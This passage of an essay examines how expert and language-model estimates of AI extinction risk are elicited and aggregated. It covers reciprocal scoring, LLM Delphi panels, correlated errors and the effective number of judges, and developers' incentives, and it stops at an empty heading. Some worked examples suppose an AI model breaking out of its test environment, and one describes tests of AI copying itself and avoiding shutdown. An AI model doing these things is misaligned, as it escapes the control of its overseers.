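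This calculation does not depend on how dangerous AI is. The scores would be the same if one bad argument had misled all the worried researchers, or all the unworried ones. The reasoning also requires strong assumptions. *Collective Revelation*, a paper on a related method, explains that results of this kind assume that independent random events determine people's opinions and that everyone knows how likely those events are. AI researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, so their opinions are not independent. They are also unlikely to agree in advance on how common each opinion might be.

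Prelec and two colleagues later used the comparison between actual and predicted frequencies to look for true answers. Many Americans wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that it is Harrisburg also know that others make this mistake, so the correct answer is more common than people predict. The method works because some people have the right information and know that others lack it. No researcher knows the probability of extinction from AI in the way that some people know a state capital, although worried and unworried researchers both tend to believe that the other side has missed something important.

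Some evidence suggests that the truth serum makes people more honest in online surveys. But it is hard to explain to respondents, who must either work through the logic or trust the organiser's assurance that honest answers will improve their score. Lehmann (2024), in a review of such methods, suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply. For surveys like that of AI Impacts, respondents' predictions of their colleagues' answers might be more useful than the scores. If respondents who give a 25% chance of extinction wrongly think that most of their colleagues agree, they know less about opinion in their field than they think, and a survey can show this even when the true risk is unknown.

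### Reciprocal scoring

A simpler scheme asks respondents only to predict other people's answers and scores those predictions. In reciprocal scoring, an organiser divides forecasters with good records into separate teams and pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. In the preprint *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue that forecasters usually do best by working out the true answer, because capable people on the other team will be trying to do the same.

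Karger, Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that strategies other than careful research can also work. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they give the same number of pandemic deaths for the next century. They could all do careful research and answer 500 million, but they could also all enter 0, and then no one would gain by changing their answer alone. The researchers show that such shortcuts stop working if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the research and believes that careful forecasters will reach the same answer. The second condition is hard to meet for AI risk, where careful people have reached answers that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

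Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another team's forecast also discourages them from using private information. A forecaster who has read an important article that the other team missed scores better by ignoring it. Large teams reduce this problem, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a larger team would not help if the information were confidential. An AI developer's employee who had seen alarming results from an unreleased model would have to ignore them to predict a team of outsiders well.

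Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that resolved within a month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups and offered five prizes of $100 in each. One group competed to predict the actual outcomes most accurately. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, they awarded the prizes at random. The table gives the median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

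| Group | Middle forecasts only | Full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| No accuracy incentive | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against outcomes on people's middle forecasts. It did slightly but significantly worse when the researchers included the ranges people gave around those forecasts. This is good evidence that predicting experts can motivate as much care as predicting events. It is weaker evidence about extinction forecasts, because the superforecasters whose answers served as the target were very accurate on these short-run questions. If a panel is badly wrong about AI, people who predict the panel perfectly will be wrong as well.

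The mathematical model in the preprint depends on the same condition. Each forecaster receives a piece of information that is right on average, and more effort makes it more precise. She then chooses a forecast *f* to maximise

U = −α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − C(*e*)

where θ is the truth, *f̄* is the average forecast, π is the size of the prize, α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and C(*e*) is the cost of effort *e*. Because everyone's information is right on average, her best guess of the truth is also her best guess of the average forecast, and she reports it. Now suppose that everyone's information is too high by 10 points. All the forecasts rise by 10 points and so does their average, so the distance *f* − *f̄* does not change. The forecasters win exactly the same prizes as before, and a larger prize makes them work harder with the same misleading information.

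The truth serum rewards honesty, and reciprocal scoring rewards accurately predicting peers' answers. Both depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI risk, and neither removes an error that everyone shares. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for existential risks but also say that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions".

The persuasion tournament included a similar test, in which participants predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range AI forecasts. These results could be a reason to trust the lower estimates, if people who understand their peers also have better judgement in general.

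A less flattering explanation is that people assume others think much as they do, in which case those closest to the middle of the group would predict the group best. Most estimates in the tournament were low and a minority were very high, so the best predictors would tend to give low estimates whatever the true risk. In a group made up mainly of safety specialists, people with high estimates would tend to predict best. To remove this effect, researchers could compare people who gave the same extinction estimate and check whether the better predictors among them were also more accurate on the questions that resolved.

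Reciprocal scoring may be more useful for comparing policies. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of US deaths from COVID-19, first with no new policy and then with each of 13 policies or combinations of policies put into effect at once. A policy's predicted effect is the difference between the estimates with and without it. A similar exercise could estimate how much a safety measure would reduce AI risk. No one could confirm the estimates, but large disagreements between the teams would at least show where the evidence is weak.

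### Panels of language models

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, apply the idea of checkable substitutes to language models acting as judges. Their method adapts the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts independently give estimates and reasons, a facilitator sends round an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. Three rounds usually take three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz replace the experts with copies of a language model, which they instruct to answer as different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another copy writes the summaries.

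When researchers can't compare a panel's risk estimates with true values, they can use tests that any reliable judge would have to pass. The judge should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should improve when it receives relevant evidence. Agreement with human experts is useful support but not a requirement, because the experts may be wrong.

Lorenz and Fritz took their known answers from published results on three sets of hacking tasks. They hid one AI system's success rate and had a five-member panel estimate it from the other systems' results. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, and their estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Predicting the average of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems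 and the tests, the correlations became negative on two of the three sets.

This shows that the panels used relevant information, but much of it may have been general knowledge of which AI systems are strong. That knowledge would help less in estimating how many criminals will use them. The panels also judged their own uncertainty poorly. The ranges they called plausible contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

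On questions from an earlier study of whether AI helps people develop malware, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one group of human experts by 5 percentage points on average. That group differed from a second human group by 16.6 points, so matching either group proves little. Language-model panels and people disagreed most about open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers, and about the distant future. In a repeat of the 2019 ice-sheet study, both models gave a median of about 65 mm for sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120 mm.

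One disagreement between the simulated and human experts came from a misread question. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the ransomware study by Barrett, Murray and colleagues, the experts saw a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two numbers when they should have estimated the payment alone. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the models' written reasoning, clarified the question and ran it again. The GPT-5.1 panel then stayed within 6% of the human median. Repeating a question is easy with language models but nearly impossible with busy experts, who would also remember their first answers.

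The simulated experts are much less varied than their job titles suggest. In the first round of the ransomware questions, different specialists played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same specialist played by different models differed by 4.8. After the models had seen the summaries, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. Five personas that agree may therefore reflect one model's opinion, and adding more personas would do little to expose an error in its training. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating disagreement between models as a better sign of uncertainty.

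They also acknowledge that their tests only partly validate the method. They consider success on checkable tasks, sensible responses to evidence and agreement with experts informative, but they say none of these can "deliver final proof", because no one can observe the quantities the panels are supposed to estimate.

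## Triangulation and the independence of sources

Surveyors can locate a distant hilltop without going there by measuring its direction from two known positions and finding where the lines cross. Social scientists borrowed the name of this method, triangulation, for checking a conclusion with sources or methods whose likely errors differ. This kind of checking seems well suited to AI risk because it requires several imperfect sources but no correct answer to compare them with, though its value depends on why the sources agree.

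### From surveying to social science

Donald Campbell, who devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix with Fiske, also helped spread the idea of triangulation. In *Unobtrusive Measures* (1966), Eugene Webb, Campbell and two colleagues argued that social scientists relied too heavily on interviews and questionnaires. People who know they are being studied may change their answers, and a second questionnaire has the same weakness as the first. The book therefore collected measures that don't involve asking people questions. At Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry, for example, the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks wore out in about six weeks, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years.

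Worn floor tiles are a crude measure of an exhibit's popularity, because tiles on the way to the toilets also wear out. But visitors who claim to prefer the steam engines in order to seem cultured don't change the wear on the tiles. If questionnaire answers and tile wear both suggest that the chicks are more popular, neither the visitors' vanity nor the route to the toilets explains the agreement.

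The sociologist Norman Denzin, in *The Research Act* (1970), listed four things that researchers can vary: the data, the investigators, the theories used to interpret the data, and the methods. Research on experts' views of AI risk has varied the data most, by asking different people in different years. It has varied the methods much less, since nearly all of it relies on questionnaires. Evidence of behavior, such as AI researchers turning down well-paid jobs at AI companies because they think the work is dangerous, would help to check what they believe, though not whether they are right.

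In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher of science William Wimsatt similarly called a result robust if several independent ways of detecting, deriving or measuring it agree. He warned that robustness can be an illusion, as in research on group selection, the idea that evolution can favour a trait because it helps a whole group to survive. Group selection appeared weak in many mathematical models, but the biologist Michael Wade found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that made it look weak. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than it had seemed.

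### Why agreement counts as evidence

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new AI model can break out of its test environment. Suppose also that evaluators of this kind report this for 60% of the models that can break out and 20% of those that can't. The report is then three times as likely if the model can break out, a likelihood ratio of 3. Someone who started with even odds should now put the odds at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

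A second evaluator with the same record runs different tests and also reports that the model can break out. If the two make mistakes for unrelated reasons, the chance of both reports is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, when the claim is true and 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, when it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 9, and the probability that the claim is true rises to 90%. But if the second evaluator copied the first one's report, both reports appear 60% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so the ratio is still 3 and the probability stays at 75%.

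Agreement is evidence because sources prone to different errors would rarely agree on a false conclusion. The sources need to be independent conditional on the truth, meaning that once we know whether the model can break out, one evaluator's report doesn't help us predict the other's. Evaluators who are independent in this sense still agree more often than they would by chance, because both respond to the same facts. In the example, when we don't know whether the model can break out, the chance that the second evaluator will report a breakout rises from 40% to 50% once the first reports one.

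### Experts who follow one another

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between specialists who disagree. He thought that counting the supporters on each side is often a mistake. If a guru's thousand followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement gives an outsider no additional reason to trust him. A rumour likewise becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it, if all four heard it from the same source.

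Goldman's proof starts from the likelihood ratio for two experts, X and Y, who both believe a hypothesis H. The ratio can be split into two factors:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

The first factor is the evidence from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, he agrees with X whether H is true or false, so the second factor is 1/1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if he agrees with X 80% of the time in either case, because 0.8/0.8 is 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds support for H only if it is more likely when H is true than when H is false. If Y had a 90% chance of agreeing when H is true and a 60% chance when H is false, the second factor would be 1.5. With a first factor of 3, the product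 would be 4.5.

Y could meet this condition by reaching his belief without X, for example by running his own experiment. He could also listen to X's reasons, look for objections X had missed, and agree only after answering them. Scientists often criticise one another, so Goldman allows that laypeople can sometimes presume that scientists' beliefs are partly independent. But when experts are divided, a small group whose members are reliable and think for themselves may provide stronger evidence than a large group. Goldman says he would not trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists.

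The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should assume sources are independent unless they have evidence against it, which would make it reasonable by default to count how many sources agree. This does not help much with AI researchers, because their shared reading and conferences are some evidence against independence.

In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady rejected Goldman's conclusion, arguing that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain his objection with a weather example in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language account of the debate. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecasts may know a lot about meteorologists even if they know nothing about the weather. If sensible people who know her record rely on her, a newcomer has more reason to believe her.

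A simple example shows the size of this effect. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and half of a city's forecasters are right 90% of the time while the other half guess. If a forecaster predicts rain and a newcomer doesn't know which kind he is, she should be 70% confident that it will rain. She then learns that a local resident always follows this forecaster, and that residents follow 80% of good forecasters but only 20% of bad ones. The chance that the forecaster is good rises to 80%, and the chance of rain to 82%. A second resident who chose the forecaster independently would raise the chance of rain to about 88%. No number of followers could raise it above 90%, because their choices are evidence only about whether the forecaster is good, and even a good one is right only 90% of the time.

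Coady is therefore right that a follower's opinion can count for something, but it probably counts for little on AI risk. Residents can learn which weather forecasters are reliable by checking their forecasts against the weather. A researcher who adopts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance of doom has good evidence that Hinton understands neural networks, which most people already knew, but no track record by which to judge his forecasts of extinction.

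Jennifer Lackey defended counting in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) by distinguishing two ways of relying on someone. In autonomous dependence, a person assesses the source's reliability, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what she already knows. In non-autonomous dependence, she just repeats the claim. Alves and Posselt illustrate the difference with three food analysts. Catarina finds gluten in a pizza that made someone ill, and Daniel finds none. Abigail wasn't there for the analysis, but she accepts Catarina's result because she knows Catarina is careful and the result fits her own knowledge of food testing. Lackey would say that Abigail's opinion adds support to Catarina's. If Abigail merely repeated whatever Catarina said, she would not be thinking like an expert, so Goldman's followers tell us little about disagreements among real experts.

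In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett replies with an example in which everyone is rational and no one copies. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time. Dawn judges by its head movements, which are equally reliable. No one ever misapplies either method. If the millions say that a chicken is male and Dawn says that it is female, an outsider should still consider the two equally likely, because once one person has judged the chicken by its strut, the others who use that method are certain to give the same answer, even if they have never met.

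Barnett concludes that one opinion is completely dependent on another if an outsider who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty. This settles the dispute well because it also explains why Abigail's opinion matters. She might have found a problem with Catarina's result, so her agreement was not certain in advance. It also means that the opinions of researchers who have never been in contact can be dependent. If two such researchers both predict dangerous AI by extending the same graph of computing power, their agreement is weak evidence that the graph is a good guide.

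Occasional disagreement doesn't prove that people are independent, either. In another of Barnett's examples, a student called Chad rolls a die for each question on a logic exam. He copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If Beth is right 90% of the time, Chad is right about 77% of the time. He disagrees with her on one question in six on average, but someone who has seen Beth's answer learns nothing more about the correct answer from his.

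### Thinking alone and thinking differently

Independence can mean that experts make up their own minds, or that they approach a problem from different perspectives. Wright (2024) argues in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that both are valuable, but that their value can't be proved from probability theory alone. He criticises the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's attempt to show that a consensus among more autonomous experts is always more likely to be true, other things being equal.

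For example, suppose the members of an independent group all accept a hypothesis 40% of the time when it is true and 10% when it is false. Their consensus has a likelihood ratio of 4. The members of a second group influence one another and therefore agree more often. Dellsén assumes that the groups are equally likely to reach a consensus on a true hypothesis, so all the additional agreement must be on false ones. The second group might then agree 40% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 20% when it is false, a ratio of 2. But if all the additional agreement were on true hypotheses, the figures could be 50% and 10%, a ratio of 5. Wright points out that dependence alone does not determine which of these happens.

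Dependence can even be useful. Two experts who can each rule out some of the alternatives may be able to rule out all of them by talking. They can still be autonomous, as long as each judges the other's reasons instead of just accepting her conclusion.

Wright's own case for independence relies on what he calls critical triangulation, the claim that a group is less likely to accept a hypothesis by mistake if it examines it from more critical viewpoints. This requires experts with different skills and knowledge, because ten identical experts who work separately are like one expert who checks the same evidence ten times. The argument is plausible, but a group that raises more objections may also reject more true hypotheses. Its agreement becomes stronger evidence only if the objections lead it to reject false hypotheses more often than true ones.

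Machine-learning authors may answer a survey independently, because each fills it in alone. But their similar training and methods limit the range of perspectives, so surveying more of them would bring in few new objections. A panel with engineers from the nuclear industry, historians of technology and computer security specialists would have more ways to notice a mistake, though each member would understand less of the problem.

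### The effective number of judges

Goldman's formula applies to yes-or-no claims. When judges give numbers, as they do in most surveys on AI risk, the more strongly their errors correlate, the less precise their average is. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as the actual group's.

Suppose *n* judges estimate many quantities. Their errors average zero and all have variance *v*, and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The variance of the error in the group's average is

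(1/*n*²) × [*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*] = *v* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*

The term *nv* comes from the judges' individual errors, and *n*(*n* − 1)*rv* comes from the tendency of each pair to err in the same direction. If *m* judges were independent, the variance of their average would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two variances equal gives

*m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The table applies this formula to a panel of 20, to the 272 experts in the MIT study and to the 1,580 respondents in the 2024 AI Impacts survey. The correlations are illustrative because no one has measured them for these groups.

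| Correlation of errors | 20 judges | 272 judges | 1,580 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 272 | 1,580 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 18.7 | 19.8 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With a correlation *r* of 0.2, 272 judges are equivalent to about 4.9 independent ones. As a group grows, its effective number approaches 1/*r*, here 5. Increasing the panel from 20 people to 1,580 would therefore add less than one effective judge. A large sample still has other uses, such as showing how common a view is among researchers, but it does little to improve an estimate of the risk itself.

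Adding a different group can help much more than enlarging the first one, provided that the two groups' errors are not strongly correlated. Suppose two groups are very large, errors correlate at 0.3 within each group, and *v* is the variance of a single judge's error. The average of one group then has an error variance of 0.3*v*, which makes it as informative as 1/0.3, or 3.3, independent judges. If errors also correlate at 0.25 across the groups, the combined average has a variance of (0.3 + 0.25)/2 × *v*, or 0.275*v*, equivalent to 3.6 independent judges. If errors do not correlate across the groups, the variance is 0.15*v*, equivalent to 6.7 independent judges.

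Thousands of additional respondents would therefore add the equivalent of either a third of an independent judge or more than three. Five people whose errors were unrelated to each other's and to everyone else's would add five, if the analyst gave them enough weight. Adding developers' staff to a survey of outside experts could give a result near either extreme, depending on how much information and how many incentives the two groups share.

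The formula relies on the generous assumptions that the judges are equally accurate and that their shared errors cancel out over many questions. If they all overestimate every risk by 10 points, adding more judges with the same bias does not reduce it.

### Why the answers do not reveal shared error

An analyst needs to know *r* to use the formula, but can't estimate it from the answers alone when the question has no ground truth. Shared error is a mistake that several judges make because of a common cause. On any single question, it moves all their answers by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

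Suppose 1,000 experts estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and their answers have a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That standard deviation reflects only the part of the error that differs from person to person, which has variance (1 − *r*)*v*. The shared part has variance *rv*. If *r* is 0, the typical error of the average is 20/√1000, or 0.6 points. If *r* is 0.2, it is about 10 points, and if *r* is 0.5, about 20 points. The same 1,000 answers could occur in all three cases, so an interval based on the sample size would be equally narrow in each, but it would accurately reflect the uncertainty about the risk only if *r* were 0.

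High agreement is just as ambiguous. Barnett notes that two people who are each right five times out of six must agree on at least two thirds of yes-or-no questions. Two people who share a misconception may agree equally often. Someone has to know the right answers to tell these two cases apart.

Researchers can look for shared errors on questions that have resolved. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, despite their different backgrounds. An analyst could calculate how strongly participants' errors correlated across resolved questions. But errors in forecasting AI test scores may have different causes from errors in forecasting extinction.

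Survey organisers could also study the causes of agreement directly. They could ask respondents which argument affected their estimate most and where they first read it. If 60% named the same essay, an outsider would have good reason to assess the essay itself instead of counting how many respondents it had persuaded. Organisers could also show a random half of the respondents a strong objection to a common argument. If that half's estimates were 10 points lower on average than the other half's, many respondents had probably been relying on the argument. This would reveal a common cause of their estimates, but not whether the argument was wrong.

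Comparing groups is a better way to discover errors than to rule them out. If one group's average is 5% and another's is 25%, and there is a single true probability, at least one average is wrong by 10 points or more. If both averages are 15%, both could still be very far from the truth.

### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

Discussion usually makes people's errors more alike, but it can also make them smaller. The Delphi method is designed to reduce errors while limiting how alike they become. Participants first answer privately, then see anonymous summaries of the group's answers before answering again, so a senior colleague can't influence the first round or use her status in the later ones.

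The private first round prevents what economists call an information cascade. Suppose people announce in turn whether they think a claim is true, and each has a private clue that is right two thirds of the time. If the first two say yes, a third person whose clue points to no should still say yes, because the evidence is two clues to one. Everyone after her will reason the same way. A thousand people may then agree because of two clues, which will both be misleading one time in nine. Public statements about AI risk come out one after another, so they are more exposed to this problem than a private survey.

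Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early use of Delphi in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to reduce American arms production by a given amount. The highest initial estimate was a hundred times the lowest, and by the end the highest was about twice the lowest. No one has been able to check which estimate was closest. The narrower range doesn't show whether the experts learned from one another or moved towards the middle because they felt uncomfortable holding extreme estimates.

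The effective number of judges can also be misleading after a discussion, because it can fall without the group's average becoming less accurate. If ten independent experts each have a typical error of 20 points, their average has a typical error of 20/√10, or 6.3 points. If they all see this average and adopt it, each expert's typical error falls to 6.3 points, the correlation between their errors rises to 1 and the effective number of judges falls from ten to one, but the group's average stays the same. Discussion improves on the first-round average only if it spreads information that averaging would miss, such as one expert's knowledge that everyone else has misread the question.

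Organisers who use Delphi should publish both the first and last rounds. The last round may contain better estimates, but only the first can show how far people agreed before they influenced one another.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Victoria Hemming and colleagues set out in a 2018 guide, is a modified version of Delphi. Experts first study the question and privately give a lowest, a highest and a best estimate. They then see how their answers compare and discuss the differences with a facilitator, who encourages them to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording. After that, each expert gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically. The experts do not have to reach a consensus, so those who remain unconvinced can say so without delaying the group.

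Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA as part of a larger procedure, which they have applied to cyberattacks. Experts estimate each part of an attack scenario separately, as in the ransomware study, and a simulation repeatedly draws values from their estimates to produce a range for the total damage. Separate estimates make disagreements easier to locate, since two experts may differ greatly on the number of attackers but hardly on the damage an attack causes.

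But dividing a problem into parts doesn't remove shared error, and can multiply it. Suppose a total is the product of three quantities, and the estimate of each is typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. If one pessimistic assumption doubles all three estimates, the total is too high by a factor of 8. Murray and colleagues recognise a similar problem in safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), where simple ways of combining confidence in the parts often assume, without good reason, that the arguments are independent.

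Few people know both AI and the relevant field of risk, so the same methodology also includes exploratory use of language models as estimators, once their results have been compared with those of human experts. This is a reasonable way to save experts' time, but if researchers choose a model because it agrees with experts, its later agreement with them is no longer an independent check.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

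In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute organised one on AI risk and reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They chose 22 participants for their opposing views. The median estimate of the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe before 2100 was 20% in the concerned group, all experts in the field, and 0.12% in the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters. The participants read background material, discussed the question at length and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

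Neither group moved much towards the other. If the gap had existed mainly because each side lacked facts the other had, this much discussion should have narrowed it considerably. The remaining disagreement probably came from more basic assumptions, such as how quickly the world can change and who has to justify an unusual prediction. Near-term events would not settle it either. One of the best questions the participants found was whether an independent evaluator would show that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap.

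If there is a true probability to estimate, one of the two medians must be wrong by at least 9.9 points. Most members of at least one group therefore probably share a large error, even though they are knowledgeable and had listened to their critics. The study can't show which group. The gap also doesn't show how divided experts are in general, because the organisers deliberately recruited people from opposite sides.

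An adversarial collaboration could also have produced unusually strong evidence if most of the sceptics had become concerned after hearing the arguments, or if the concerned group had become sceptical. Few people would have predicted either result, and by Barnett's reasoning, agreement counts for more when no one could have predicted it. The two groups did agree more on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics doubted a catastrophe this century much more than they doubted that AI could eventually do great harm, and a survey that asked only about 2100 would have missed this.

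### The agreement of 241 language models

The closest agreement yet on the extinction question comes from language models. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question. Each model gave a probability, a 90% interval, a brief explanation and the most likely cause. Kauk repeated every query five times and compared the results with 1,321 AI researchers' answers to the 2023 survey.

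| | Language models | AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers. Averages over five runs were also fairly reliable, with a coefficient of 0.85, where 1 means that all the variation comes from lasting differences between models.

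The models' median is the same as that of the researchers who answered in December 2024, but Kauk does not treat this agreement as successful triangulation between people and machines. He writes that the models' answers "are not independent judgments" and probably reflect their training data, including published expert polls, as well as developers' choices about how the models should behave. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

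Most of the models can't have learned the 10% from the 2024 survey, because AI Impacts published those results only in September 2026 and half of the models came out before 5 March. But they could have learned it from earlier sources. In the 2023 survey, 10% was already the median answer to the version of the question about losing control of AI, and well-known researchers had often mentioned it.

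An analyst who assumed the 241 answers were independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.3 points for their mean, and might report that the risk was between 9.6% and 10.8%. But the models learned from much of the same text, so a correlation of 0.9 between their errors seems a reasonable guess. At that correlation, the 241 models would provide only as much information as 1.1 independent judges. Given the standard deviation of 4.6 points between models, their shared error would typically be about 14 points, which is larger than the estimate itself.

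The agreement has also grown. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among those released on or after that date. Newer models may agree more because they are more capable and closer to a correct answer, but also because they share more training data or similar training methods. People's opinions can also converge because they have better evidence or because they have all read the same thing.

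More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, a result that is harder to explain as simple copying. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads) to 13.2% at $16. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models have some information about their own abilities and base their answers partly on it, but he does not claim to have shown this. There are more ordinary explanations, such as that a larger model may retain more of the literature on AI risk or give more weight to specialists who are worried.

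Kauk suggests testing whether models' estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. No one can do this with human experts, who have already read the published estimates. A developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with the published estimates and one without, and ask both the same question in several wordings and languages. If the model without them answered 2%, the 10% would have come largely from the published estimates. If it still answered 10%, it would not have copied the number, but it could still have learned the arguments that led people to choose it.

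## Incentives and information shared by developers' staff and outside experts

When developers' staff and outside experts agree about a risk, they may be responding to the same facts or making the same mistake. They could share an error because of money and careers, selection into the field, common reading and social circles, or dependence on information that only developers have. Each could push estimates up or down.

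### Money and careers

An employee whose shares gain value when her company releases a model has a financial incentive to believe that the model is safe. The sums are large. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI at one that could exceed $1 trillion. Outside experts who do contract work for a developer or hope to work there have a weaker form of the same incentive.

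In medicine, researchers can compare many studies with different sponsors. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. No one has measured a similar effect on estimates of AI risk.

Other incentives encourage alarm. A safety researcher's job matters more if the danger is great, and a non-profit that studies catastrophes will struggle to raise money if catastrophes seem unlikely. A company may also benefit from sounding worried, since investors could conclude that a technology able to destroy humanity must be very powerful.

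Legal liability can encourage either reassurance or warnings. An internal message that calls a model dangerous could help someone who later sues the company, so staff have a reason to write reassuringly. But a company that sells shares can get into legal trouble for not disclosing a risk. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story, says that Anthropic plans to warn investors of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers might recommend such a warning even for a remote risk, so it reveals little about how likely Anthropic's managers think a catastrophe is.

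The available survey data don't show a consistent bias among company researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Those working for firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Almost none of them named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% of university researchers. Both results fit a bias towards reassurance. But researchers in firms were also more likely to name jobs as their main worry (9%, against 7% in universities), even though job losses are an embarrassing subject for companies that sell automation.

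There is also some evidence against the theory that safety specialists exaggerate the danger to attract funding. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports answers from 59 attendees of a February 2026 summit for leaders in the field. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less of their community's resources on the danger of AI systems seizing power. When asked to choose up to three areas that most needed more money and effort, only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. People trying to raise money for that research would probably have answered differently. However, many attendees may work on policy, which ranked much higher.

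### Selection into the field

Many safety specialists chose their work because they already considered AI dangerous, and the summit survey's organisers acknowledge that this is probably true of their respondents. The forecasting critic titotal commented that predictions of when artificial general intelligence will arrive have the same problem, because people who think it is far away have less reason to make AI safety their career.

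Enthusiasm about AI also affects who becomes an AI researcher. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of AI researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate survey. The researchers may know more about the benefits, but people who expected AI to do more harm than good were less likely to choose the profession.

Resignations can change a company's average opinion without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 employees put the risk of catastrophe at 40% and the other 80 put it at 5%. If half of the more worried group resign, the average falls from 12% to 8.9%, and a second survey might seem to show that the staff had become less worried.

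Those who stay may also have an unusual combination of beliefs. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, told Palisade Research he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Someone who saw the same danger but thought safety research was useless would have less reason to stay. Safety staff as a group may therefore be too optimistic about whether safety research works, even if they rate the danger as high.

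### Common reading and social circles

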